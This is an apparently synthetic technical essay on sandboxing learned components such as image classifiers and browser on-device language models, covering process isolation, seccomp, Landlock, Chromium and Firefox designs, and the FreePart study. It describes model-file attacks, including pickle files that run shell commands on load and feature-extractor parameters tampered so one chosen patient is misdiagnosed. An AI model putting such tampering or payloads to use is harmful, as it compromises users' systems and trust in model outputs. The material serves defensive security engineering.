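# Process isolation of learned components as a security boundary

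## Processes, learned components and the ways they fail

Process isolation means running the parts of a program as separate processes, so that a fault or an intruder in one part cannot read or change the memory of the others. Web browsers, mail servers and remote-login services have used it for years, and developers now apply it to learned components too. A learned component is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from trained parameters, such as an image classifier, a language model or the model that steers a car. It includes the code that loads and runs those parameters. Such a component can fail even when its code has no faults, which makes it harder to say what a process boundary is good for.

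A small photo program, for example, stores a user's pictures and copies new ones to an album shared with relatives, except for pictures of documents, which stay private. To recognise documents, the program uses a classifier that takes in an image and returns a label with a confidence score, such as "document" with 0.97 or "beach" with 0.88. The classifier runs in its own process. The main process, which holds the password to an online account and acts on the labels, is the trusted process.

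### Two processes and a kernel

A process is a running program with its own memory. Virtual memory keeps processes separate. The processor translates each address in a program's instructions into a position in the memory chips, using a table that belongs to the running process. Address 5000 in the classifier and address 5000 in the main process therefore lead to different places. Unless the two processes share some memory, no entry in the classifier's table leads to where the main process keeps the password, so the classifier has no address for it. If the classifier's code tries an address that has no entry, the processor stops the instruction and passes control to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which normally ends the process.

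This scheme depends on controlling who can change the page tables. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, explains this using a machine that has two numbers instead of a table: the lowest address the current program may use, and how far beyond it the program may go. Hardware checks every memory reference against these numbers. A single bit in the processor determines whether software may change them, and an ordinary program can switch that bit on only through an instruction that also jumps to a planned entry point in the supervisor, their word for the kernel. Page tables have since replaced the two numbers, but the planned entry point is still used for system calls, which are requests for the kernel to do something such as open a file, start another process or send data over the network. A process can compute on its own memory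 without a system call, but it needs one for nearly everything else.

The two halves of the photo program also communicate by making requests to the kernel. Inter-process communication (IPC) is any way for processes to exchange data, such as sockets, pipes, message queues and shared memory. The photo program uses a socket. The main process writes the bytes of an image to the socket, the kernel copies them across, and the classifier reads them, computes a label and a score, and writes those back.

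Gülmez, Nyman and colleagues (2023), in *Friend or Foe Inside?*, name two benefits of this arrangement. One is integrity, since a malicious process cannot access another's memory. The other is resilience, since if a damaged image crashes the classifier, the main process detects that the socket has closed and can start a new classifier. The arrangement does not provide what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete isolation, in which no information or control can flow between compartments, because the classifier has to receive photos.

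### Fewer rights for the riskier part

Separate memory does not by itself reduce a process's rights. On most desktop systems, a second process started by the photo program runs under the same user account and can open the same picture files and network connections. Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles apply here. Least privilege holds that every program should run with only the rights its job requires. Complete mediation holds that the system should check every access to every object for authority, which requires a reliable way to identify who is making the request. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings to designers, not as absolute rules.

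The classifier needs its parameter file, some processor time and one socket, but not the photo library, the password or the internet. A sandbox is a process from which the operating system withholds most of these resources.

OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to remote computers, shows what the division can achieve in ordinary software. Its server used to keep superuser rights for as long as a connection lasted, because it had to sign with the machine's private key and open terminals for users. One exploitable error anywhere in its code could hand the machine to an attacker. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into a privileged parent, the monitor, and an unprivileged child, and called the technique privilege separation. (The "separation of privilege" in the 1975 list is a different idea, a lock that needs two keys.)

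The child switches to a user identity that nothing else uses, confines itself to an empty directory, and handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request over a socket. The monitor checks the request against a table of those valid at that stage of the login. It serves some requests only once, and it shuts down if it receives one that is not allowed. The child never holds the private key; it submits a hash and the monitor returns a signature.

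After the split, 67.7% of the lines of code, including third-party libraries, ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues roughly estimated from this that two thirds of future programming errors would give an attacker no extra privileges, assuming errors are spread evenly through the code. Past vulnerabilities are better evidence. The split would have contained an integer overflow in the code that processes network packets and a flaw in the zlib compression library. No audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found the zlib flaw. The monitor's interface remained exposed, since a compromised child process can send it malformed requests, and so did the kernel, which the design assumed was secure.

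The division barely slowed OpenSSH. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds, up from 0.767, because the socket between the two halves carried little data. The photo program sends every picture through its socket, so it may slow down more.

A larger difference is that OpenSSH's privileged monitor verifies the password itself, so a compromised child cannot log anyone in by reporting that the password was correct. The photo program's main process has no comparable test for the classifier's output, because if it could determine without the classifier whether a picture shows a document, it would not need the classifier.

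### What a learned component consists of

"The classifier" is shorthand for several things that live in one process and go wrong differently.

The parameters are numbers, often millions or billions of them, set by training. They do nothing by themselves; the model runtime, which is ordinary code such as the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, loads them and computes the outputs. For each photo, it combines pixel values with parameters, layer by layer, until it has one score per label. *Modular Learning Component Attacks* (Zhang, Ji and Wang, 2017) divides that computation into two functions. A feature extractor *g* turns an image *x* into a list of numbers that describes it, and a classifier in the narrow sense, *f*, turns the list into a label, so the whole computation is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The division matters because developers often take *g* ready-made from somebody else and train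 only *f*.

Before a photo program's classifier can run, an input parser has to turn the picture file into a grid of pixels. Image decoders are commonly written in C or C++, where an error in calculating a length can let a malformed file overwrite memory. Some components also store state. If the user moves a mislabelled picture to the right place, the classifier might save that correction to disk, where it outlasts the process, and consult it from then on.

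Parsers and runtimes have the same kinds of bugs as other software. Parameters and stored state can hold wrong numbers, which the runtime will process the same way as correct ones.

### Four failures

The table lists four ways the photo classifier can fail and how each failure appears at the two points where it might be detected: the trusted process at the other end of the socket and the kernel.

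| Failure | In the photo program | What the trusted process receives | What the kernel handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, no attacker | A creased passport page comes out as "beach" | A well-formed label, possibly with a high score | The usual reads and writes |
| Output steered by a crafted input | A scam letter with slightly altered pixels comes out as "beach" and goes to the relatives | A well-formed label | The usual reads and writes |
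| Tampered parameters or training data | One particular passport comes out as "beach"; other pictures get their normal labels | A well-formed label | The usual reads and writes |
| Attacker's code running in the process | A malformed picture overruns a buffer in the decoder | Anything: true labels, false labels, malformed messages, a closed socket | Whatever calls the attacker tries |

A component is misbehaving if its code runs as written but its outputs are wrong or steered. It is compromised if an attacker can run arbitrary code in its process.

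When the classifier mislabels a picture, it does nothing that the kernel would refuse. It reads the picture from the socket, decodes it, multiplies and adds, and writes a label. If the program first scales every picture to the same size, a typical image network executes nearly the same instructions for a beach as for a passport, and only the values differ. The processor checks that each address has an entry in the table, and the kernel checks that the process may make each call. Neither check depends on what the bytes mean, so both give the same result for a right label and a wrong one. The letter with altered pixels is just another set of values in the same buffer, and the tampered parameter file has the usual size and is opened at start-up as normal. Complete mediation can hold at every step and the passport still ends up in the shared album, because the trusted process uploaded it with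 rights that it properly had.

The trusted process is little better at detecting wrong labels. A low score may hint at an error, but wrong labels can have high scores, and an attacker who can manipulate the label can often manipulate the score too.

Tampering is the hardest of these to catch by testing, because the attacker can leave the test results almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a skin-cancer screening system. They adjusted the parameters of a genuine feature extractor step by step to move one chosen patient's image towards the class they wanted, stopping before the changes became noticeable on a reference set of other images. They did not need to know how the rest of the system worked. The chosen patient got the wrong diagnosis every time, while results for everyone else differed by less than 2.5%. No parameter changed by as much as 0.001. The paper is inconsistent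 about how many changed (3.3% in the abstract, under 3.3 per thousand in the introduction), but both figures are small. The networks date from 2017, so the success rate should not be assumed to hold for current models. Whatever the rate, process isolation does not block the attack, which consists entirely of changed numbers in a file that the component is allowed to read.

Once an attacker's code runs in the classifier's process, it may try to open the photo library, contact a server or interfere with other processes. Each attempt needs a system call, which the kernel can refuse if someone has written rules that forbid it. Even without such rules, the code cannot access the main process's memory. But a compromised classifier can also do everything that a misbehaving one does. It can keep sending well-formed labels, including false ones when that suits the attacker, and the trusted process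 cannot tell from the labels whether the classifier is compromised or only misbehaving.

A hostile picture can cause a wrong label if its pixels exploit what the network has learned, and it can compromise the process if its file structure exploits a bug in the decoder.

### When the model file is itself a program

Tampering with a model file can lead directly to code execution, because some model formats hold instructions as well as numbers. The most common of these is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Reading a pickle file is a form of deserialization, which turns stored or received bytes back into program objects. As *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes, the file is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. Legitimate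 models use these instructions to rebuild their own data structures. An attacker can instead name `os.system`, which runs a shell command, and the command executes while the model is loading, before the classifier processes any photos. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that models "are programs" and that running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code.

In the photo program, the classifier's process should therefore load the file containing its parameters. If the main process loads the file and passes the parameters across, any command hidden in the file runs with the main process's rights, and the process boundary does not contain it.

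Pickle is still common. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures are consistent with new publishers moving away from pickle, but they don't measure a decline, because the earlier one includes years of older models and the studies identified pickle files differently. One pickle model in the newer group had 7.2 million downloads a month.

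PyTorch offers a restricted loader that lets a pickle file call only functions on a short approved list. The loader rejects some legitimate models because they need functions that are not on the list. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 repositories that contained only pickle models and found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader rejects. Some libraries turn the restriction off to keep such models working. The loader is also a parser, and its own bugs can be exploited. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434* records a flaw that allowed command execution despite the restriction in versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0 fixed that flaw, but a later entry in a public vulnerability database, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), reports that a crafted file can corrupt memory under the same restriction and may lead to code execution.

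Formats such as SafeTensors store only the parameter values, with no instructions to execute, which largely prevents a tampered file from compromising the process that loads it. They do not protect against the altered feature extractor in the skin-cancer experiment, because a SafeTensors file could store its parameters as easily as those of the genuine one.

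## What the operating system enforces around a learned component

Keeping executable code out of the parameter file closes one route into the classifier's process, but a crafted picture can still exploit a bug in the image decoder or the model runtime. The kernel's rules for the process then determine what the attacker can do, and there are few such rules unless a developer has added some.

### A second process under the same account

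An ordinary second process runs under the user's account, so an attacker who takes over the classifier can directly open the photo library, the user's other documents and any password saved in a file. *The Rule Of 2*, a developer guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, counts every process that runs as the user as highly privileged because it can do anything the user can do.

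A classifier that runs under the same account as the main process may be able to read that process's memory. Page tables stop the classifier's instructions from addressing this memory directly, but Linux also has system calls that read another process's memory, because debuggers need them. Some Linux systems let a process use these calls on any ordinary process under the same account. Others, including Ubuntu by default, allow them only on a process's own descendants, which protects the main process from a classifier that it started.

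A second process without a sandbox still provides stability. Chromium (2021) includes a "no sandbox" type in its list of sandbox types, with the same rights as the browser. Its usual purpose is to move code that deals with third-party software into another process, so that a crash there leaves the browser running.

The classifier could run under its own account, as the unprivileged half of OpenSSH does. This protects the user's files only if the process cannot switch back to an account with access to them. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare rents out containers for running untrusted code, and its *Sandbox security* warns that every process in a container has superuser powers. File permissions do not restrict such a process, whichever account it runs under.

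### Starting the classifier in the right order

On Linux, the photo program could start its classifier in six steps:

1. The main process starts the classifier as a new program and gives it one end of a socket.
2. The main process opens the parameter file for reading and passes the open handle through the socket.
3. The classifier loads its runtime libraries and any drivers it needs.
4. The classifier gives up its rights to files, devices, the network and most system calls.
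5. The classifier reads the parameters through the handle.
6. The main process sends the first photo.

Creating the classifier's process needs care because Linux creates a process by copying an existing one, including its memory. If the main process has already read the account password, the copy contains it too, and page tables don't protect it there because that memory belongs to the classifier. Loading a new program into the copy replaces the memory, but environment variables and open files can survive, so the main process has to remove any it does not want to share. Android clones each new process from a template process, the zygote, instead of copying the application.

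A handle is a number that refers to a file the kernel has already opened. The kernel checks permissions when it opens the file, so the classifier can use the handle to read its parameters without permission to open files. This is dangerous if other files are left open by mistake, because changing the account or adding a file rule later does not close existing handles.

The classifier loads libraries and drivers before the restrictions take effect because loading them often requires files and devices that it should not have later. It loads the parameters afterward because a pickle file can run commands while it loads. If the classifier loaded such a file before step 4, the commands would run with all the rights that the process was about to give up, and could prevent it from giving them up. The classifier also opens photos only after the restrictions take effect, since a malformed photo might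 take over the decoder.

Chrome runs language models on the user's computer in its "on-device model process", which starts up in a similar order. In Chromium (2023), the process first loads the machine-learning library. On Windows, Linux and ChromeOS, it then normally creates and destroys a test device on each graphics processor so that the drivers are in memory before the sandbox starts. On Linux and ChromeOS, it also starts a broker, a helper process that opens files for the sandboxed process if they are on a fixed list. The code for these steps runs without the sandbox, and Chromium (2025) keeps it in a separate file so that security reviewers examine it explicitly.

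On Windows the launching process applies the restrictions, according to *sandbox.h*, a Chromium header file, while on Linux and macOS the new process restricts itself. Self-restriction works only if the new process is still running the code its developers wrote, which is another reason to keep untrusted data away from it until the restrictions are in place.

The browser then sends the model files to the process as open handles, a little later than in the photo program. The interface definition in Chromium (2023) gives most of these handles a read-only type. The handle for the weights (the model's parameters) has a general file type, with a note to developers that it should also be read-only. If the browser opened that file for writing, a compromised process could change the parameters for every later session.

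### What each restriction stops

Linux has no single sandbox switch. Developers combine several mechanisms, each of which covers only some of what a process can do.

The system-call filter, seccomp, is a small program that the kernel runs whenever the process makes a system call. It receives the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, and it can allow the call, refuse it with an error or end the process. A filter for the classifier might allow it to read and write handles that are already open, allocate memory and exit, but not to open files, start programs or create network connections. This also protects the kernel, because the attacker cannot exploit a bug in a call that the filter refuses.

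A seccomp filter cannot let a program open the parameter file but not the photo library, because the system call is given the file's name as a memory address, and the filter cannot read what is stored there. This is why Chromium uses handles and a broker. The filter also does not examine the bytes written to a permitted socket, so it does not stop a learned component from sending a false label.

A process cannot remove a filter once it is in place, and any filter added later can only tighten the restrictions. By default, a filter covers only the thread that installs it and any threads that thread later creates. Graphics drivers may start other threads, so a process that loads the drivers before installing a filter has to ask the kernel to apply the filter to all its threads.

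Landlock, which Linux has included since 2021, supplies the file rules that seccomp cannot. A process names the directories it needs and what it will do there, such as reading or writing, and the kernel refuses the rest from then on. The process needs no special rights to do this. With Landlock, the classifier could open a folder of label names but not the photo library. Landlock has no effect on files that are already open. Its first versions also did not cover some requests, such as asking for a file's size and date, so an attacker might still learn that a file exists.

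Using namespaces, the kernel can give the classifier its own process list, directory tree and set of network connections, and the classifier cannot refer by name to anything missing from them. A container is largely a set of namespaces combined with resource limits. But the processes inside still make system calls to the same kernel as the rest of the machine, so namespaces do little to protect the kernel from them. Namespaces also don't separate processes within one container. In Cloudflare's containers, all processes can read the same files and connect to the same local ports, so if two users share a container, each one's code can read the other's work.

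The photo program can cut off the classifier's network access by putting it in a namespace without network connections or by blocking the system calls that create them. Either way, a compromised classifier cannot contact the attacker's server directly. It might still get data out through another program with network access, including the main process, which uploads pictures based on the classifier's labels. Exceptions to the ban can also leak data. Cloudflare gives the example of a sandbox with internet access for downloading software packages, where any code inside can also send a stolen access token to any server. A safer setup keeps general access off and passes requests through a handler outside the sandbox, which allows only the package site. If general access stays on, connections that the handler does not intercept go out unfiltered.

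Quotas limit how much processor time and memory a group of processes can use. If a picture expands to an enormous size when decoded, the kernel can enforce the memory quota by ending only the classifier, which could otherwise exhaust the computer's memory and bring down the main process. The usual memory limit does not cover memory on a graphics card. A classifier can also stop answering while staying within its quota, so the main process needs its own limit on how long it waits for an answer.

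### Chromium's rule of two

Restricting every process this tightly would be a lot of work, so developers need a way to decide which code requires it. Chromium's rule of two allows a piece of code to have at most two of these properties:

- it handles untrustworthy inputs
- its programming language does not prevent memory errors
- it runs with high privilege

An input counts as untrustworthy if it comes from an unverified source or has a format that is hard to parse. C and C++ count as unsafe languages, while Rust, Java and Python count as safe. The photo program's classifier has all three properties if it decodes relatives' pictures in C++ under the user's account. Its developers could rewrite the decoder in Rust or sandbox the process. They could not accept only pictures from verified sources, because a photo program cannot verify all its pictures.

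The argument for the rule is that memory errors are common. The Chromium project quotes an estimate by Matt Miller of Microsoft that they account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities fixed in security updates each year. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of 130 publicly listed critical bugs in Chromium were obviously memory corruption. These figures are several years old and come from browsers and operating systems, so they do not measure how often model runtimes have memory errors.

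Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* apply the rule to learned components. The guidelines treat a model like any other memory-unsafe code. Its layers of arithmetic offer an attacker little to exploit in the abstract, but developers implement models in memory-unsafe languages and often add helper code that parses images, audio or video. A model that processes complex untrustworthy data therefore has to run in a sandbox, unless a separate sandboxed process parses the data and passes on something simple, such as a grid of raw pixels.

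The guidelines make an exception for models that only split text into numbered pieces, called tokens, before computing an output. They do not count this splitting as complex processing, which is a judgement about risk. Tokenizers take different paths through their code depending on the text, and Chromium's own guide associates such branching with exploitable bugs, but text is much simpler to parse than a video file.

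The guidelines also distinguish the model from its inputs. If Chrome can verify where a model came from, for instance because the browser's update system delivered it, developers may assume it is as safe as the rest of Chrome's code. The model still needs a sandbox if its inputs are complex and come from the web. For models supplied by websites, a trusted process has to control which operations the model can use, because a model file describes a computation and may be hard to parse safely.

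The rule addresses memory errors, so it doesn't cover other ways to run code. Python counts as a safe language, so a developer following only the rule might conclude that a Python program running with the user's full rights can safely load a pickle file.

### The on-device model process on each platform

Chrome's on-device model process handles untrustworthy inputs in an unsafe language, so under the rule of two it should not have high privilege. How far Chromium restricts the process's privilege depends on the operating system.

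| Platform | What confines the on-device model process |
|---|---|
| Windows | A sandbox like that of Chrome's graphics process, with AppContainer, a Windows feature that gives a process a restricted identity |
| macOS | A profile that lists the permitted files, graphics services and system settings |
| ChromeOS | A system-call filter chosen for the processor or graphics hardware, and a broker for files |
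| Other Linux systems | The graphics process's filter in the source code; no sandbox in Chromium's published list |
| Android | No sandbox of its own in Chromium's published list, only the limits on Chrome as a whole |

Chromium's published list, *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, describes the on-device model process as unsandboxed on Android and on Linux systems other than ChromeOS. In August 2026 the list still carried the label "Last updated for M128", a version released in August 2024. The label may not apply to every row, since a May 2026 copy in Chromium's repository has the same label but differs on whether the graphics process has a sandbox on Linux. The two copies agree about the on-device model process.

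The source code suggests that the on-device model process is sandboxed on Linux, so the published list is probably out of date for that system. The filter code in Chromium (2012), a file begun in 2012 and extended since, assigns this process the same filter as the graphics process, with one additional memory call allowed. Chromium (2017) classes only the "no sandbox" types as unsandboxed, and the on-device model type is not one of them. Developers also had to loosen the rules for this process in Chromium's *ondevice*, a code change that allows access to files needed by a library for neural-network arithmetic. That change would have been unnecessary if the process had no sandbox anywhere. The code alone does not prove that every release starts the process with the filter on, and command-line options can turn it off.

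Chrome has less choice on Android, where the operating system sets the policy and an application can run a process either with the browser's own identity or in a very restrictive domain called `isolated_app`. That domain blocks nearly all devices and system services, the network and most files. A process that needs the graphics processor probably cannot work there, which would explain why the list shows both the graphics process and the on-device model process as unsandboxed on Android. Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design* acknowledges that unsandboxed helpers have no privilege separation from the browser, because they run under the same user ID. The Android sandbox still stops them from reaching other applications' data.

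AICore, an Android system service, runs Google's Gemini Nano model on behalf of applications. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, AICore has no direct internet access and is isolated from most other software packages, with exceptions that only a full system update can change. An application that uses AICore does not need to run the model under the application's own identity.

The macOS sandbox is less restrictive than its name suggests. Chromium's *on_device_model_execution.sb* (2023), as shipped with Chromium 139, allows the model process to list the user's preference folder, read settings for graphics drivers, communicate with several graphics services, and read and write in the user's cache and temporary directories. A compromised model process could leave a file in one of those directories for another program to pick up.

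These differences affect how Chromium ranks bugs, because its developers judge a flaw's severity by the least-sandboxed platform on which it occurs. While Android remains on the list, a memory error that affects Android counts as a flaw in an unsandboxed process, even if most users run Windows.

### Firefox's inference process

Firefox has a comparable process for speech recognition and text generation. Mozilla's *HWInference* documentation describes a process that only takes an input, runs a model on it and returns the result. Its sandbox resembles the one for Firefox's graphics process, but without access to the display server or fonts. In Mozilla's *Bug 2010070*, a developer planned to block all file access except to a cache of compiled graphics programs, and to write policies for Linux and Windows as well. But the documentation describes a dedicated profile only on macOS. On Linux and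 Windows, the process uses the general policy for Firefox's helper processes.

Firefox's main process finds or downloads the model and passes an open handle to the inference process, as in the photo program. This also saves memory, since the inference process can map parts of a large file into its address space as needed instead of copying the whole file. An older inference process, described in Mozilla's *Architecture*, receives the model file's path and opens the file itself, so it must retain some way of opening files in the model store. It also contains a JavaScript engine to run JavaScript versions of model libraries.

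A JavaScript engine usually has to write new machine code into memory and then run it, and an attacker can use the same ability. The newer process runs no JavaScript, so Mozilla expects to be able to remove this ability on macOS eventually by building the process as a separate program, but it has not yet done so.

Firefox runs two copies of the newer process under the same policy, one for web pages and one for the browser's own features. The browser's copy handles prompts and page text from many websites. A malicious page that took over the copy for web pages would not find those prompts and text in its memory.

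### Crashes and restarts

A sandboxed classifier can still crash, and the main process must then handle the photo that was being classified. Since the photo program uploads everything except documents, the safe choice is to treat a photo with no label as a document and keep it private. Retrying the photo in a new classifier is risky, because a file that crashed the decoder once will probably crash it again. The program could instead set the photo aside and continue with the next one.

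The kernel may also kill a classifier that is working normally. Android kills processes that use too many resources, and models use a lot of memory. Mozilla gives this as a reason to run inference in a separate process, so that Android kills that process rather than the whole browser.

Automatic restarts can help an attacker. Many exploits depend on guessing where something lies in memory and crash the process when the guess is wrong, so each restart allows another guess. Firefox therefore stops relaunching its newer inference process after a set number of consecutive unexpected exits. It runs one copy for all web pages and another for the browser's own text generation, and counts their exits separately, so a page that keeps crashing the web copy does not disable the browser's. However, one hostile page might reach the limit and stop the web copy from restarting for other pages. Mozilla notes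 that developers could divide the process further, for example by website.

A crash limit does not stop an attacker whose exploit works the first time. The process keeps running, now with the attacker's code in it, and the main process continues to receive well-formed answers. Ending the process when nobody needs it at least removes that code from memory. Firefox normally does this soon after the last user has finished, although the browser's copy may wait briefly in case another text-generation request arrives. The next process starts with clean memory, but it has the same bug and may read files that the previous one left behind.

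### What still has to work

All these restrictions depend on the kernel, because it maintains the page tables, runs the filters and checks the file rules. An attacker who exploits a kernel bug through a permitted system call can bypass all the restrictions. Chromium places the kernel at the highest level of privilege, together with the firmware and any hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). These, along with the drivers and the main process, make up the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold.

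Learned components make the trusted computing base harder to reduce, because many need a graphics processor. Chrome's sandbox for on-device models is based on the one for its graphics process. The graphics sandbox allows communication with drivers that, in Chromium's words, "may not be expecting untrusted input". A system-call filter that allows this communication cannot protect the driver from a malformed request.

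The software that sets up the sandbox also belongs to the trusted computing base. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc, a program that starts many Linux containers, fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-31133). It could let a maliciously built container escape to the host system even though the kernel was working as designed. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) likewise notes that container isolation depends on how the host is configured and where the container's image came from.

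Configuration errors are easy to miss because a model gives the same answers with or without a sandbox. For some processes, including those that display web pages, Chromium tests the filter at start-up by making a system call that the filter should refuse, and stops the process if the call is not refused. Chromium's Linux code does not run this test for on-device models. In the photo program, the classifier could run a similar test after step 4 by trying to open a file in the photo library and exiting if it succeeds.

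## Where to divide the program, and what the division costs

A sandbox restricts a whole process, so all the code in that process has the same rights and can reach the same memory. What an attacker gains from a bug in the image decoder therefore depends on what else the developers put in the decoder's process. The photo program has one boundary so far, around the entire classifier. Its developers could put less code inside that boundary or add other boundaries.

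| Boundary | What a compromised part can still reach | What the boundary puts out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Around the whole model runtime | The parameters, every photo sent for classification, every label | The password and the rest of the photo library |
| Around the input parser | The picture files it decodes and the pixels it passes on | The parameters, the saved corrections and the runtime's memory |
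| Between stages of the pipeline | The data in its own stage and whatever it hands to the next | The memory of the other stages |
| One process per user or website | That user's or site's inputs and results | Everyone else's inputs and results |

A boundary around the whole runtime is the simplest to build, because the two sides exchange only a photo and a label. But an attacker who uses a malicious picture to take over the decoder gains access to the entire classifier and to every later photo and label.

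If the decoder runs in its own process, the same attack cannot reach the parameters or the labels, but the attacker can still choose the label indirectly. A compromised decoder that receives a passport page can pass on the pixels of a beach, which the classifier correctly labels "beach", and the main process then uploads the passport. If the decoder keeps running, it can do this to every later photo. Using a new decoder process for each photo would limit the damage to the hostile picture, but the program would have to start a process every time.

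The runtime still needs a sandbox after this split, because a plain grid of numbers can trigger bugs too. Ahad, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FreePart*, examined 241 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in four libraries: 172 in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, 44 in the image library Pillow, 22 in the computer-vision toolkit OpenCV and 3 in the array library NumPy. Most were in functions that load data or compute on it. The sample is small compared with the 3,049 vulnerabilities that Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*.

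Dividing by user matters most on a server, where one process may hold pictures from many people. The photo program has only one user, but it could divide by source instead, with one classifier for pictures from the user's own camera and another for pictures that other people send. A malicious picture from a stranger would then never share memory with the user's photos.

### How FreePart divides a program

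FreePart is a system that divides a program between stages. Ahad and colleagues read the code of 56 popular programs that process images and other data, and found that all of them load data, compute on it, and then display or store the result. Each stage reads what the previous stage produced without changing it. FreePart uses this pattern to sort library functions into four groups, according to where each function moves data:

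- loading functions bring data from a file or device into memory
- processing functions read from memory and write to memory, as image filters and neural-network layers do
- visualizing functions use the windows and other objects of the graphical interface
- storing functions move data from memory to a file or device

Each of the four groups runs in its own process, and the application's code runs in a fifth. OpenCV alone has 1,405 functions, so FreePart assigns functions to groups automatically. It analyses the source code for system calls and memory assignments, then runs the libraries' examples and tests to find data movements that this analysis missed. Some functions, such as conversion to greyscale, are used in several stages, and FreePart runs these in whichever process is already handling the data.

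The application does not need rewriting. When it calls OpenCV's `imread()` to open a picture, a substitute function with the same name sends the request to the loading process and returns the result.

When the application moves from one stage to the next, FreePart makes the data created in the earlier stage read-only. Developers have to describe any custom data structures they want protected. Each process has a system-call filter that allows only the calls its group of functions needs. Some functions need a dangerous call only on their first run, for example to load a library, so FreePart runs every function once before it applies the filter.

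Ahad and colleagues illustrate the design with OMRChecker, a program that grades scanned multiple-choice sheets. A student submits a sheet that exploits a memory error in `imread()`. In the undivided program, the attack can overwrite the coordinates of the answer boxes and make the program misread every student's answers. FreePart runs `imread()` in the loading process and keeps the coordinates in the application's process, where the attacker's code cannot address them.

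When loading and processing run in separate processes, pictures have to move between them. FreePart avoids sending them through the application, which often does nothing with them. It gives the application only a reference to each picture, and the processing process copies the picture directly from the loading process when it needs it. About 95% of copies were made directly between the two processes.

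The evaluation of FreePart covered 23 open-source applications that use OpenCV, Caffe (an older neural-network library), PyTorch or TensorFlow. FreePart stopped all the attacks, which were built from 18 real vulnerabilities. The applications passed their own test suites and ran 3.68% slower on average, with a range of 2.6% to 4.9%. Without the shorter copying route, the average slowdown was 9.7%.

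About half the vulnerabilities could only crash a program. For these, stopping an attack means confining the crash to one process. In a drone that follows people by camera, a malformed picture would normally crash the whole control program, and the drone would fall. With FreePart, only the process that loads pictures crashed, and the user could still land the drone.

### Attacks outside FreePart's test

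Ahad and colleagues did not test FreePart against wrong outputs. They excluded attacks on the learning algorithm, such as altered pixels, and FreePart passes a wrong answer from one stage to the next just as it would a correct one. They also excluded bugs in the application's own code and assumed that the kernel was secure.

A compromised stage can also cause wrong outputs. The loading process in OMRChecker handles every sheet, so an attacker who controls it could alter other students' sheets before they reach the processing stage. Ahad and colleagues treat this only as a crafted input to the next stage. That is fair as far as memory is concerned, but the grades would still be wrong. They also argue that an attacker in the processing stage has little control, because the computation would probably overwrite any corrupted values. This is convincing if the attacker can change only a few bytes,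 but one who can run code there could wait for the computation to finish and then change the result.

Stealing data is harder. A compromised loading process might hold other users' pictures, and a compromised processing one might hold face recognition results, but the filters on both block the system calls that write to files or send data over the network. The filters are not especially strict, though. The one for OpenCV's loading functions allows 43 system calls, including one that opens files and one that creates directories, so an attacker could put small amounts of stolen data into directory names for another program to read.

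In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea of different rules for different stages to tampered model files. They list the actions they expect from a model while it loads, computes outputs or trains. Their tool traces system calls and reports any action not expected in the current phase. They observed no missed attacks or false alarms in tests on 31 demonstration attacks and 77,974 models from Hugging Face. The tool detects attacks on the host computer but does not divide the program into processes. Like FreePart's, its threat model excludes attacks on a model's predictions.

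### A cost example

FreePart's overhead is low partly because it uses only four groups. An example with assumed values shows why the number of calls and the amount of data matter so much. Suppose that one inference takes 5 milliseconds, a round trip between two processes takes 20 microseconds, and memory can be copied at 10 gigabytes per second. For *n* calls and *b* bytes copied per inference:

added time = *n* × 20 microseconds + *b* ÷ 10 GB/s

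If an inference takes 5 milliseconds, making one call to another process adds 0.02 milliseconds, or 0.4%. Making a separate call for each operation in a 1,000-operation network adds 20 milliseconds, or 400%. Copying 8 MB, about the size of an uncompressed 2.7-megapixel photo, adds 0.8 milliseconds, or 16%. A socket normally copies data twice, into the kernel and out again, which doubles this to 32%.

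The position of the boundary can matter as much as the number of processes. If a separate decoder scales each photo to 224 by 224 pixels, it sends only about 150 KB. Copying that once takes 15 microseconds, or 0.3% of the inference time.

Measurements of OMRChecker by Ahad and colleagues show the same effect in a real program:

| How OMRChecker is divided | Calls between processes | Data copied | Running time |
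|---|---|---|---|
| One process, with important data made read-only | 0 | 0 | 54.1 s |
| All library functions in one other process, with shared memory | 12,411 | 0.0 GB | 54.9 s |
| FreePart's four groups | 12,411 | 0.4 GB | 55.6 s |
| Every library function in its own process | 12,411 | 42.7 GB | 121.8 s |

The last three versions make the same number of calls, so most of the difference in their running times probably comes from copying. The finest division took about 67 seconds longer than the version with shared memory, or 1.6 seconds per gigabyte copied. The example above assumed 10 GB/s, or 0.1 seconds per gigabyte, so it may underestimate how long copying takes when a program also has to pack, unpack and wait for the data.

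Finer division does not always improve security. Splitting the functions at random into five groups instead of four raised average overhead 1.4-fold, mainly because of two drawing functions that the program calls often and that share a lot of data. Neither had a known vulnerability, so separating them brought little benefit.

For these reasons, designers usually keep an entire inference on one side of the boundary and use shared memory for large inputs. Shared memory avoids copying the inputs, but a compromised process may be able to change them while the other process is reading them.

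### What site isolation costs Chrome

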